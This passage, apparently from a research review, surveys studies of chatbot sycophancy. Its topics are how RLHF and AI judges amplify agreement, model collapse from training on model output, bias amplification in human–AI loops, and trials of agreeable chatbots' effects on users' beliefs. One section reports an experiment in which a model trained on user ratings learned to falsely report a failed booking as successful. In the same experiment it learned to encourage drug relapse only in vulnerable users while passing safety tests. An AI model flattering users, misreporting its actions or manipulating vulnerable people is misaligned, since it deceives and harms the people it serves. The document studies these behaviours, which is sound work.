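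*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) presents this analysis and also shows that training doesn't necessarily increase sycophancy when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose one correction in ten over agreement 99% of the time, but choose agreement over the other nine 60% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but corrections have a higher average reward, so gentle training makes the model less sycophantic.

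Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy, and the increase grew with the number of answers. On the other prompts, picking answers this way reduced sycophancy. Preference training can therefore correct most misconceptions and still reinforce a large minority of them.

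Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the reward gap, and the model would continue to agree 20% of the time. They prove that this is the smallest change that stops sycophancy from rising, but they did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when selecting among answers. The penalty is hard to apply because it requires recognising, during training, which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them.

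### How much raters favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic rating dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of preference. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6%.

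"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. A reward model may therefore penalize a correction more for being curt than for contradicting the user.

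Using this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 reduced two kinds of sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, which used the reward model's scores as rewards, the language model gave more biased feedback on users' texts and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so it can't all come from reinforcement learning.

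Bhattacharjee and colleagues returned to the Anthropic dataset and added two others. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

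Much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. But for false claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The preference evidently depends heavily on who the raters are and what instructions they are given.

One reason, Shapira and colleagues suggest, is that people who rate answers to their own prompts may share a mistake in the prompt, so an answer that agrees with it looks correct to them. Chatbot Arena voters and people who click a thumbs-up button both rate answers to their own prompts. The pattern fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

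Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. The labels look less biased than that explanation implies. But the researchers didn't train a model on them, and the example above shows how much strong training can magnify a modest preference.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge might reduce sycophancy, and Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for doing so. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI judge can reintroduce the problem. They had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the rules for social harmony, a good answer should "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

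They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, using judges that emphasised one of 20 such values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to emphasise its opposite. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended. The researchers had selected values that were likely to cause problems. When they tested 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant grading rule can train a model to be sycophantic, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial training.

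### Training on the reactions of individual users

An older experiment shows what might happen if a developer trained directly on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool failed in a way the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

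In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about wishes such as returning to drugs. Only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and a short description of each user hinted at whether that person was gullible or independent. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable to encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often did not increase.

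The usual safeguards only partly helped. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

Language models played the users, and the researchers built the vulnerability into the ratings, so the experiment can't measure how common vulnerable users are. It does complicate the distinction between shared and personalised systems, because a single model with one set of parameters, trained on everyone's ratings, still learned to treat users differently. Training on pooled ratings therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will make its users more alike.

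### Training on text from earlier models

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained chains of small models on one another's output to see what knowledge they lose over time. The simplest was a word-trigram model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it.

The first model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later model learned from a text of the same length that combined its predecessor's output with a share of fresh text from the book. Le counted the rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) still in the training text after 12 generations. The last column shows how much worse the final model predicted unseen text by Darwin, measured as its perplexity (the standard measure of such errors) divided by the starting value.

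| Fresh data per generation | Rare words kept | Rare words from the fresh part alone | Growth in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | – | 7.7 times |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.3 times |

With *Moby-Dick*, the shares of rare words kept differed by at most 0.02. Chance explains nearly all of the loss. A word that occurs once in 30,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample of that size, while a word that occurs ten times has a chance of less than 1 in 20,000. Drawing words at random from the previous text, without any language model, predicted the results to within 0.03.

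Le describes retained knowledge with a formula. Let *q* be the share of items, such as words or facts, that the chain of models still holds correctly:

*q*(next generation) = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − *u*) × *q*

Over time, *q* settles at φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − *u*)), where φ is the chance that fresh data supply an item, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and *u* is the chance that the fact itself changes between generations.

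In the Darwin experiment, 30% fresh data supplied a share of φ = 0.4. With that value, and assuming that σ = 0.8 and no facts change, *q* falls from full knowledge to 0.88, then 0.82, and settles at 0.77, close to the measured 0.75. If one fact in ten changes per generation, *q* settles at 0.70 instead. Without fresh data, it falls towards zero.

Treating σ as constant is a simplification. With no fresh data, a constant 0.8 per generation would leave 7% of rare words after 12 generations, but Le measured 20%. The most fragile words disappear first, and those that remain are less likely to be lost.

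Facts that change cause a different kind of damage, because the model gives an outdated answer instead of none. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, on sentences about them. Each generation continued from the previous one's parameters and received 30% fresh data. When nobody moved, models in later generations named the right city for 65% of people. When 40% of people moved between generations, accuracy fell to 28%, and another 21% of answers named a city where the person used to live. Models trained only on fresh data stayed at about 53% to 55% accuracy throughout.

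### Old archives and human selection

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can avoid model collapse by letting synthetic text accumulate alongside the original data instead of replacing it. Le's trigram experiment supports this. When each generation trained on all earlier texts, the chain kept every rare word, although its prediction error still grew by a factor of 1.3.

This is a strong reply for knowledge that stays the same. But an archive can't supply facts that changed after it was written, and it may keep outdated ones in circulation. Le didn't report a test of growing archives in the world of changing facts, so it is uncertain how much they would help there.

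Another reply is that people choose which outputs to publish, so the next model learns from a selection. Le cites work by Ferbach and colleagues on retraining with this kind of curation. Choosing by the same standard each time moves a model towards the highest-scoring outputs and reduces variety. This resembles preference training spread over several generations. If each round of selection multiplied the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.5, as in the earlier example, five rounds would have the same effect as training at β = 5. Curation improves a model only by the curators' standard, which might not reward accuracy.

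Automatic filters can be worse than no selection. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output with the highest probability under the model, 5% of rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57% for a random half. In the trigram experiment, a filter that favoured rare words kept more of them but also kept the errors around them, and predictions of human text became worse.

Commercial models are much larger than these, and their developers mix, filter and archive data in ways that Le's experiments don't reproduce. Even OPT-125m resisted collapse better than expected from random sampling alone. When every generation restarted from the same pretrained parameters, it kept 59% of rare words after ten generations without fresh data, compared with an expected 33%. Many chatbots can also look up current facts on the web, which none of the experimental models could do.

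The experiments can't show whether or when a commercial model would lose a given piece of knowledge. The mechanism applies more widely than the specific numbers do, because any finite text omits some rare items and any copied text can go out of date. Le predicts that models will fail first on fast-changing subjects, which researchers could test on commercial systems.

### Who pays for fresh data

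All these remedies depend on someone finding new information, and people may do less of that once they can ask a model. People in Le's theory can look for new information, unlike those in the averaging model, but doing so takes effort.

The argument builds on Rogers' paradox, which the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, so it spreads, but copied knowledge goes out of date when the world changes. Copying stops spreading when it is no more beneficial than learning for oneself, and by then the population is no better off than one in which nobody copies.

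Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out subtracts 0.3, so people who find out for themselves gain 0.7. Asking the model takes no effort, so the average gain from asking equals the share of the model's answers that are right. Suppose 5% of facts change between model releases. While most people still write about what they found out themselves, the model is right up to 95% of the time, and asking is the better choice. More people then ask, and their writing repeats the model's answers, including outdated ones. Later models learn from that writing and become less accurate, until the average gain from asking also falls to 0.7.

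If copying is otherwise perfect, the share of fresh data at that point is *u*(1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *u*)), where *c* is the cost of finding out. Here that share is 12.3%. If models write 30% of all text directly, 17.5% of people must still find things out for themselves, and if models write 60%, 31% must. Some people must do so even in a world that never changes, because imperfect copying keeps losing knowledge.

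The result depends on everyone facing the same cost of finding out. When Le spread costs evenly from 0 to 0.6, with models writing 30% of the text, the average gain rose to 0.84, and people with high costs benefited most. The theory also assumes that people know how accurate the model is. If they overrated it, they would keep asking it when this was no longer worthwhile, and could end up worse off than before the model existed.

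The outcome changes when users check the model's answers. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, checking lowers a user's gain by 0.05 and always exposes a wrong answer, and finding the right answer without the model lowers it by 0.3. If the model is right 70% of the time, a user who checks, and finds the right answer when the model is wrong, gains an average of 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.86. Users who trust the model without checking, or who don't use it at all, gain only 0.7. Checking therefore spreads, and because checkers write down correct answers, the next model improves. In Le's solution, the model's accuracy and everyone's average gain both settle at 1 − 0.05/0.7, or about 0.93. Some people still ask without checking and benefit from those who do.

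Checking has this effect only if it takes little enough effort, below 0.21 in this example. Le cites a simulation by Collins and colleagues that also avoids the paradox when people relearn what the AI got wrong. But neither Le's equilibrium nor the benefit of checking has been tested on trained models or real users, and assuming that checks are perfect is optimistic. In the delusional-spiral model, where outside facts could also mislead, occasional checking didn't correct a convinced user's false belief. Real checks probably fall between these two cases, depending on the subject and whether the user consults an independent source or asks another chatbot.

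## Experiments that run the whole loop with people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) is the most complete attempt to study both directions of influence with real people. It reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. Only one of the three main experiments runs from people to an AI system and back to people. The other two used systems that had not learned from the participants.

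### A small bias grows in a network

Fifty people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second per array and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but the participants answered "sad" 53.1% of the time.

Glickman and Sharot used these 5,000 answers to train a convolutional neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images. The network classified 65.3% of 300 new arrays as "sad". When they trained it on the correct labels instead, it classified 96% of new arrays correctly and showed almost no bias, so the network's design did not cause the bias.

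A new group of 50 people first judged arrays alone and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 arrays, each person gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then switch. The answers people gave before seeing the network's matter most, because they reflect what people had picked up from earlier arrays. The share of "sad" among these answers rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. By then people had moved about three quarters of the way from their starting rate to the network's.

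More bias did not necessarily mean more mistakes. The answers in the training data were correct 63% of the time, and the network trained on them was correct 66% of the time. Anyone who copied the network outright would have become much more biased than the people who trained it, but no less accurate. They would have made different mistakes, because the network, judging by the figures, called about half of the happier arrays sad but only a fifth of the sadder ones happy.

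The network also preserved a bias that people were losing. In the original group, 56.7% of answers in the first block were "sad", but only 51.9% in later blocks. The second group also started with a slight bias, which disappeared before they saw any of the network's answers. Because the training data included everyone's early answers, the network learned the early bias, and the second group then acquired it again from the network.

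### Why noisy answers enlarge a bias

A network scores best in training if it gives each array its most likely label. Suppose that 35 of 100 arrays are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy and 30 are hard to tell. People working quickly call 70% of the clearly sad arrays sad, 30% of the clearly happy ones and 60% of the hard ones. That makes 24.5 + 10.5 + 18 = 53 "sad" answers. A network that always gives the majority answer calls all 35 clearly sad arrays and all 30 hard ones sad, for a total of 65. The 12 extra "sad" answers come from the hard arrays, which people called sad only 60% of the time.

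These numbers are invented, and the real network made many more mistakes than this ideal one. But if the explanation is right, the same bias should grow more when the labels are noisier, and Glickman and Sharot tested this. They first switched 3% of the correct labels, so that 53% were "sad". A network trained on these had a bias of 3 points, no larger than the bias in its data. They then used random labels, of which 53% were again "sad", and the network called every array sad. Nothing in those images helped to predict the label, so the best strategy was to answer "sad" every time and be right 53% of the time.

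A system that stated how uncertain it was, or that varied its answers in the same proportions as people do, would pass on the 60-to-40 lean without enlarging it. A system exaggerates the lean when it gives a single best answer in every doubtful case. Strong preference training can similarly magnify a modest preference among raters.

### The same chain with people in the middle

For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 people. Each saw 100 of the original answers and then judged ten new arrays. They answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, close to the original 53.1%. A final group saw these people's answers and did not become more biased.

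The network's answers were more biased than the human ones and were also labeled "AI", so either the bias or the label could explain why they influenced people more. To separate the two effects, two more groups of 50 saw answers under the wrong label.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "Sad" answers, first to last block | Switched when the other answer differed |
|---|---|---|---|
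| Network | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 32.7% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | A person | No significant change (average 51.5%) | 11.3% |

Whether people switched answers depended mostly on the label. They switched in about a third of disagreements with a supposed AI, even when the answers came from people. The gradual change in their own judgements depended on both the actual source and the label. Human answers made people more biased when labelled as AI, but had no measurable effect when labelled honestly.

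The all-human chain is a weaker control than it appears because its middle group passed on a bias of less than 5 points, while the network passed on 15. The final group therefore had much less bias to pick up. The two mislabelled groups partly solve this problem, but each had only 50 people, so the sizes of the separate effects remain uncertain.

### Accurate and biased systems

In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people watched 100 moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. They worked with three programs in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one made errors about as large but in both directions. As before, people gave their own estimate first and then saw the program's.

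People's average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased program, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate one. The noisy program had neither effect. In follow-ups where 50 people used only one program for five blocks, the biased program produced a bias of 5.0 points and the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points. Participants believed that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

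The accurate program showed people the correct figure after every estimate, and any correct feedback would probably have had the same effect. The experiment shows that people can learn accuracy from a system as readily as bias. It does not show that a system trained on people's answers would become accurate enough to teach them.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When prompted for photos of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. Fifty participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing these images and in 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. Since the patterns contained no people, the experiment can't show whether AI images have more influence than ordinary photographs with the same imbalance.

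### Later tests of the separate steps

No independent team appears to have repeated the whole face experiment, but later studies support parts of it. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, simulated AI recommendations shifted people's choices towards or away from gender stereotypes, depending on which direction the recommendations favoured. The researchers repeated the result with twice as many people per group. People had the recommendations available when they chose, so they may simply have followed them.

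*Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested whether an AI's bias persists in people's judgments after they stop using it. Participants classified tissue samples with the help of a system that always got one type of sample wrong, and then continued without it. A warning that AI can make mistakes reduced how much of the system's bias people adopted. The period without AI included only five samples of the type the system got wrong, so the study provides little evidence about how long such a bias lasts.

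In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o and other models were more biased than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces. Noisy human data could explain the difference, but the study did not trace the bias to its source.

### When machines introduce something better

In a transmission chain, each participant receives what an earlier one produced and passes on a new version. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) used such chains to test whether people would keep a good strategy that a machine had found. The 1,155 participants solved ten-move puzzles in which each move gained or lost points. The best strategy, which people rarely use, was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards.

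Fifteen populations started with eight people, and another 15 started with five people and three programs trained on 1,000 puzzles. Each population then had four more generations of eight people, who saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from.

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person learned it from the machines, and people in every later generation still used it in nine of those populations. The mixed populations' advantage over the human-only ones shrank, however, from about 405 points in the first generation after the machines to about 229 in the last.

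These players knew who had scored well, but the people judging faces never learned which answers were right. This difference seems to matter a lot. In a simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners copied a random player instead of a successful one. The machines had also learned from the puzzles themselves, so they had no human errors to exaggerate.

Players also received scores in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026). Over ten rounds, they tried to guess a hidden word, and the scores showed how close each guess was in meaning. Each round started with the best guess from the previous one. Groups that mixed people with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored 87.8 on average, and groups of Gemini alone scored 65.3. All-human groups had caught up with the mixed ones by the last two rounds, so the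 AI helped people improve faster more than it improved their final result.

This study also measured how people and Gemini each changed when they worked together. Gemini scored higher and guessed a wider range of words with people than with only copies of itself. People also guessed a wider range of words, but their scores did not improve significantly. Part of the benefit came from combining different kinds of player, since groups of Gemini and GPT-5.1 scored 72.8, a gain about a third as large as the one from adding people.

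### Variety in stories and ideas

Stories have no correct answer, so experiments with them measure only ratings and variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o repeatedly chose a neighbour's story and rewrote it. Stories by GPT-4o alone were the most varied at first, but they drifted towards shared themes such as dreams and the cosmos. Stories from the mixed network became more varied and ended up the most varied, but their average creativity rating was 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4o alone. Each condition appears to rest on a single network, because 625 contributions are just enough to fill one grid of 25 positions 25 times.

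Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided writing into planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision, with 333 people and AI agents in different roles. Stories written entirely by AI were again rated more creative than human ones, but this time they were less varied. A single human planner made the AI-written stories more varied without lowering their ratings, and the added variety lasted through every later AI stage. Human revision also added variety but lowered the ratings. Human drafting or reviewing added much less variety.

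In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), 844 people proposed unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tyre. Each saw ideas from earlier participants, and some also saw a few or many ideas from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI ideas made people's own ideas more varied, but no more creative. Variety fell steadily when people saw only one another's ideas and stayed roughly level when they also saw many AI ideas, so the AI ideas mostly prevented convergence.

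| Study | Length of chain | Measure | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues, puzzles | 5 generations | Share of moves matching the machine's | People who learned from machines stayed closer to their strategy |
| Li and colleagues, word search | 10 rounds | Share of different words within a game | 0.37 for AI alone and 0.58 for mixed groups; variety across games fell over time in mixed and all-human groups |
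| Shiiku and colleagues, story networks | 25 rounds | Differences in wording between stories | Down 0.034 for AI alone, up 0.098 for the mixed network |
| Li and colleagues, staged writing | 6 stages | Differences in meaning between stories from one prompt | Up with a human planner, and the gain lasted |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, object uses | 20 responses | Differences in meaning between ideas | Down among people alone, roughly level with many AI ideas |

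The two story experiments had conflicting results on whether people or AI write more varied stories, probably because they started differently. In the network experiment, everyone began with the same story about a man named John who had lost his key. People kept John and the key, while GPT-4o soon dropped them. The staged experiment had no story to preserve, so human planners could go in different directions. An AI can therefore appear to add variety because it drops parts of the story it was given.

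Whether a fall in variety is bad also depends on the task. In the word search, variety fell as scores improved, because players were closing in on the hidden word. The stories have no correct answer, so the shift towards cosmic themes is a loss only if readers value having other kinds of story.

None of these chains involved retraining. Brinkmann's machines finished learning before any person saw their moves, and researchers generated the ChatGPT ideas in advance. In the other experiments, people influenced the models only through the text or scores given as input.

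### After the first turn of the loop

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they trained their network on people's answers only once and never retrained it on the answers of the people it had influenced. A second turn of the loop wouldn't necessarily increase the bias. In the invented example, suppose that people who had worked with the network called 26 of the 30 hard arrays sad instead of 18, for a total of 61. A network retrained on these answers would still call 65 arrays sad, because it already called every hard one sad. The bias would rise further only if people began to call most of the clearly happy arrays sad. The result could differ for other tasks, and the lock-in model shows how confidence could build up over many turns, but nobody has yet tested this with people and a retrained network.

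No published experiment seems to have retrained a current chatbot between rounds and measured how its users' beliefs changed, either. The closest is *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which researchers had GPT-4.1 generate gestures for Pepper, a humanoid robot, and collected feedback from 50 people. They fine-tuned the model on this feedback and repeated the process, for a total of five rounds and 250 participants. Each round used new people, so the experiment could show how the model changed but not how repeated use changed anyone. Cursor's retraining cycle is much faster, but its published results don't cover users' beliefs.

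Adaptation within a conversation is easier to study. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) paired people with GPT-5 or with another person for 50 rounds of a game in which one partner describes an image and the other has to identify it. Partners in such games usually develop a shared shorthand. Pairs of people did so, as did pairs of language models, but mixed pairs did not. The mathematical models of the loop don't allow for the possibility that two sides that can both adapt may fail to adapt to each other.

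Most of these experiments lasted minutes and used tasks with little at stake for participants. Someone who sees faces for half a second has no reason to defend an opinion about them and no time to check it. People have firmer views about politics or their own health and can consult other sources, so the face experiment may overstate how easily they would change their minds about these subjects. It could also understate the effect of a system that people use every day for years.

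Evidence over longer periods is rare. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, cite an analysis of four centuries of recorded Go games. Professionals began to depart from familiar openings after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but in the long record this disruption was modest and brief. Openings had been growing more alike since the 1980s, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Researchers whose data began in 2016 could easily have attributed that convergence to AI.

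## Trials of agreeable chatbots and users' beliefs

The delusional-spiral model assumes that agreement alone can make people surer of what they already think. If that is true, the effect should show up in trials where researchers randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in how much they agree with users, then measure people's beliefs, choices or feelings. All of these trials studied influence in only one direction, because no chatbot learned from its users. Their results also depend heavily on the comparison. An agreeable chatbot may look harmful when compared with one that points out mistakes, but harmless when compared with no chatbot.

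### Guessing a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, adapted a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, though a natural guess is "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, the 557 participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied the new sequences between rounds, and the groups differed in how it chose them.

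| New sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the participant's guess (such as 8, 10, 12) | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Broke the participant's guess (such as 2, 8, 14) | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Default GPT-5.1, with no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident and rarely found the rule. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found it. With about 100 people per group, that is roughly 12 people compared with 6 in the default group, so the difference could easily be chance. The examples people saw mattered more than the praise.

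Batista and Griffiths explain the result with a model of people who, like the naïve user in the delusional-spiral model, assume that the evidence is unbiased. If 10% of these people start with the right guess and the chatbot only gives examples that fit each person's guess, about 10% end up certain of the right rule and 90% end up certain of a wrong one. The group becomes more confident but no more accurate. In the random group, the large fall in confidence was mostly an improvement, since about 70% of these people had the wrong rule.

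In the random group, 16.1% of people quit before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose examples always fitted. Counting the dropouts as failures would narrow the fivefold gap between random and default sequences but hardly close it.

The larger gap in the design is that no group worked without a chatbot. In Wason's original task, people chose their own test sequences and overwhelmingly chose ones that fitted their guess, so the default chatbot may have done little more than reproduce what people do without help. The trial shows that the default chatbot failed to supply useful evidence, but not that it left people worse off than having no chatbot.

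### Novices with mistaken ideas

When helping with a real problem, a chatbot can agree with the user's diagnosis and still write working code. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs. Each student used a highly agreeable chatbot for one program and a less agreeable one for the other, in varying order. Before and after each session, the students rated 12 statements about the program on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

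With the less agreeable chatbot, students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one, compared with 5% with the agreeable chatbot, which was not significantly different from no improvement. They relied on both chatbots about equally often, but with the agreeable one they spent much more of their time following bad advice. One student asked about a problem the program didn't have, received code for it, and spent several turns trying to make that code run.

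The less agreeable chatbot also moved students' wrong beliefs towards the truth, and the agreeable one did not. Neither changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already right. When Bo and colleagues counted only how many statements each student judged correctly, regardless of confidence, the two chatbots did not differ significantly, so students' confidence shifted more than their judgements of what was true did.

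This comparison probably overstates what people would gain from a less sycophantic version of an ordinary chatbot. A separate model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, so the less agreeable one had more information about the student's mistakes than a commercial chatbot would. The students had also written down their hypotheses first, because the chatbots had behaved alike in pilot tests when people simply asked what was wrong, which gave the sycophantic one little to agree with.

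### Political opinions and personal conflicts

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on topics people feel strongly about: gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the four groups in the first experiment. One group's chatbot had no special instructions, one affirmed the participant's view, one challenged it, and a control chatbot talked about cats and dogs.

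Short conversations with the affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. People who had talked to an affirming chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The third experiment tested the effects of validation and information separately. One-sided facts explained most of the change in attitudes, and validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the results of the number puzzle, where the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise.

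The chatbots without special instructions are closer to what people use. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, summarise the experiments as showing that these standard models had no effect on political attitudes and that the specially instructed ones shifted attitudes only some of the time. They also cite a study by Sun and Wang on self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery raised trust in the AI but left attitudes to the cars largely unchanged.

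Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models' responses contradicted that verdict 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read either an affirming or a critical reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people with the affirming AI rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. They published a later version in Science in March 2026, with three experiments,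 2,405 people and the same conclusion.

The two effects are a half and a third as large in people's own conflicts as in imagined ones. The results from real conflicts are the better guide to ordinary use, and they are still large for a single conversation. But the experiments had no group without AI. In the imagined disputes, the other reply took the forum's side against the participant, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the real conflicts, no one heard the other person's account, so we don't know how many of those who felt more in the right were mistaken.

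### When a sycophantic chatbot brings choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or what the stock market would do over three years. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either had no conversation or talked for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots: an ordinary one, or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both kinds of chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

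The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument when the argument suited the participant. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no conversation. The gap between them shrank by 0.22 standard deviations.

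The gap shrank significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks. It grew significantly in one, which is no more than would be expected by chance. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow.

Sycophancy still had an effect. The chatbot with the extra instructions was 59 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that suited the participant, and it brought people's views together less than the ordinary chatbot did. But it did not push their views significantly further apart than having no conversation did, probably because both chatbots also gave useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people's answers more alike and improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

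The benefit is less clear in most of the tasks, which have no correct answer. People who differ in generosity or willingness to take risks should make different choices, so convergence could mean that some people moved away from the choices that suited them. Conlon and Schwardmann take the rise in confidence in these tasks as a sign that people found the advice informative. But confidence is poor evidence of that, because it also rose in the number puzzle, where people learned almost nothing from the default chatbot.

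The results of the two large trials with a control group are more alike than their titles suggest. In both, a single conversation with an ordinary chatbot did not push people towards extremes. Chatbots instructed to affirm users made political attitudes more extreme but did not polarise economic choices. This difference could arise because people have usually heard the arguments about gun control before, whereas a few minutes of advice on an unfamiliar savings problem can easily bring up something new. However, no one has tested both kinds of question in the same trial.

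### Three weeks of personal advice

Even a harmless single conversation could start a slow change. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of personal advice with 3,075 people, all using GPT-4o. One of the studies lasted three weeks.

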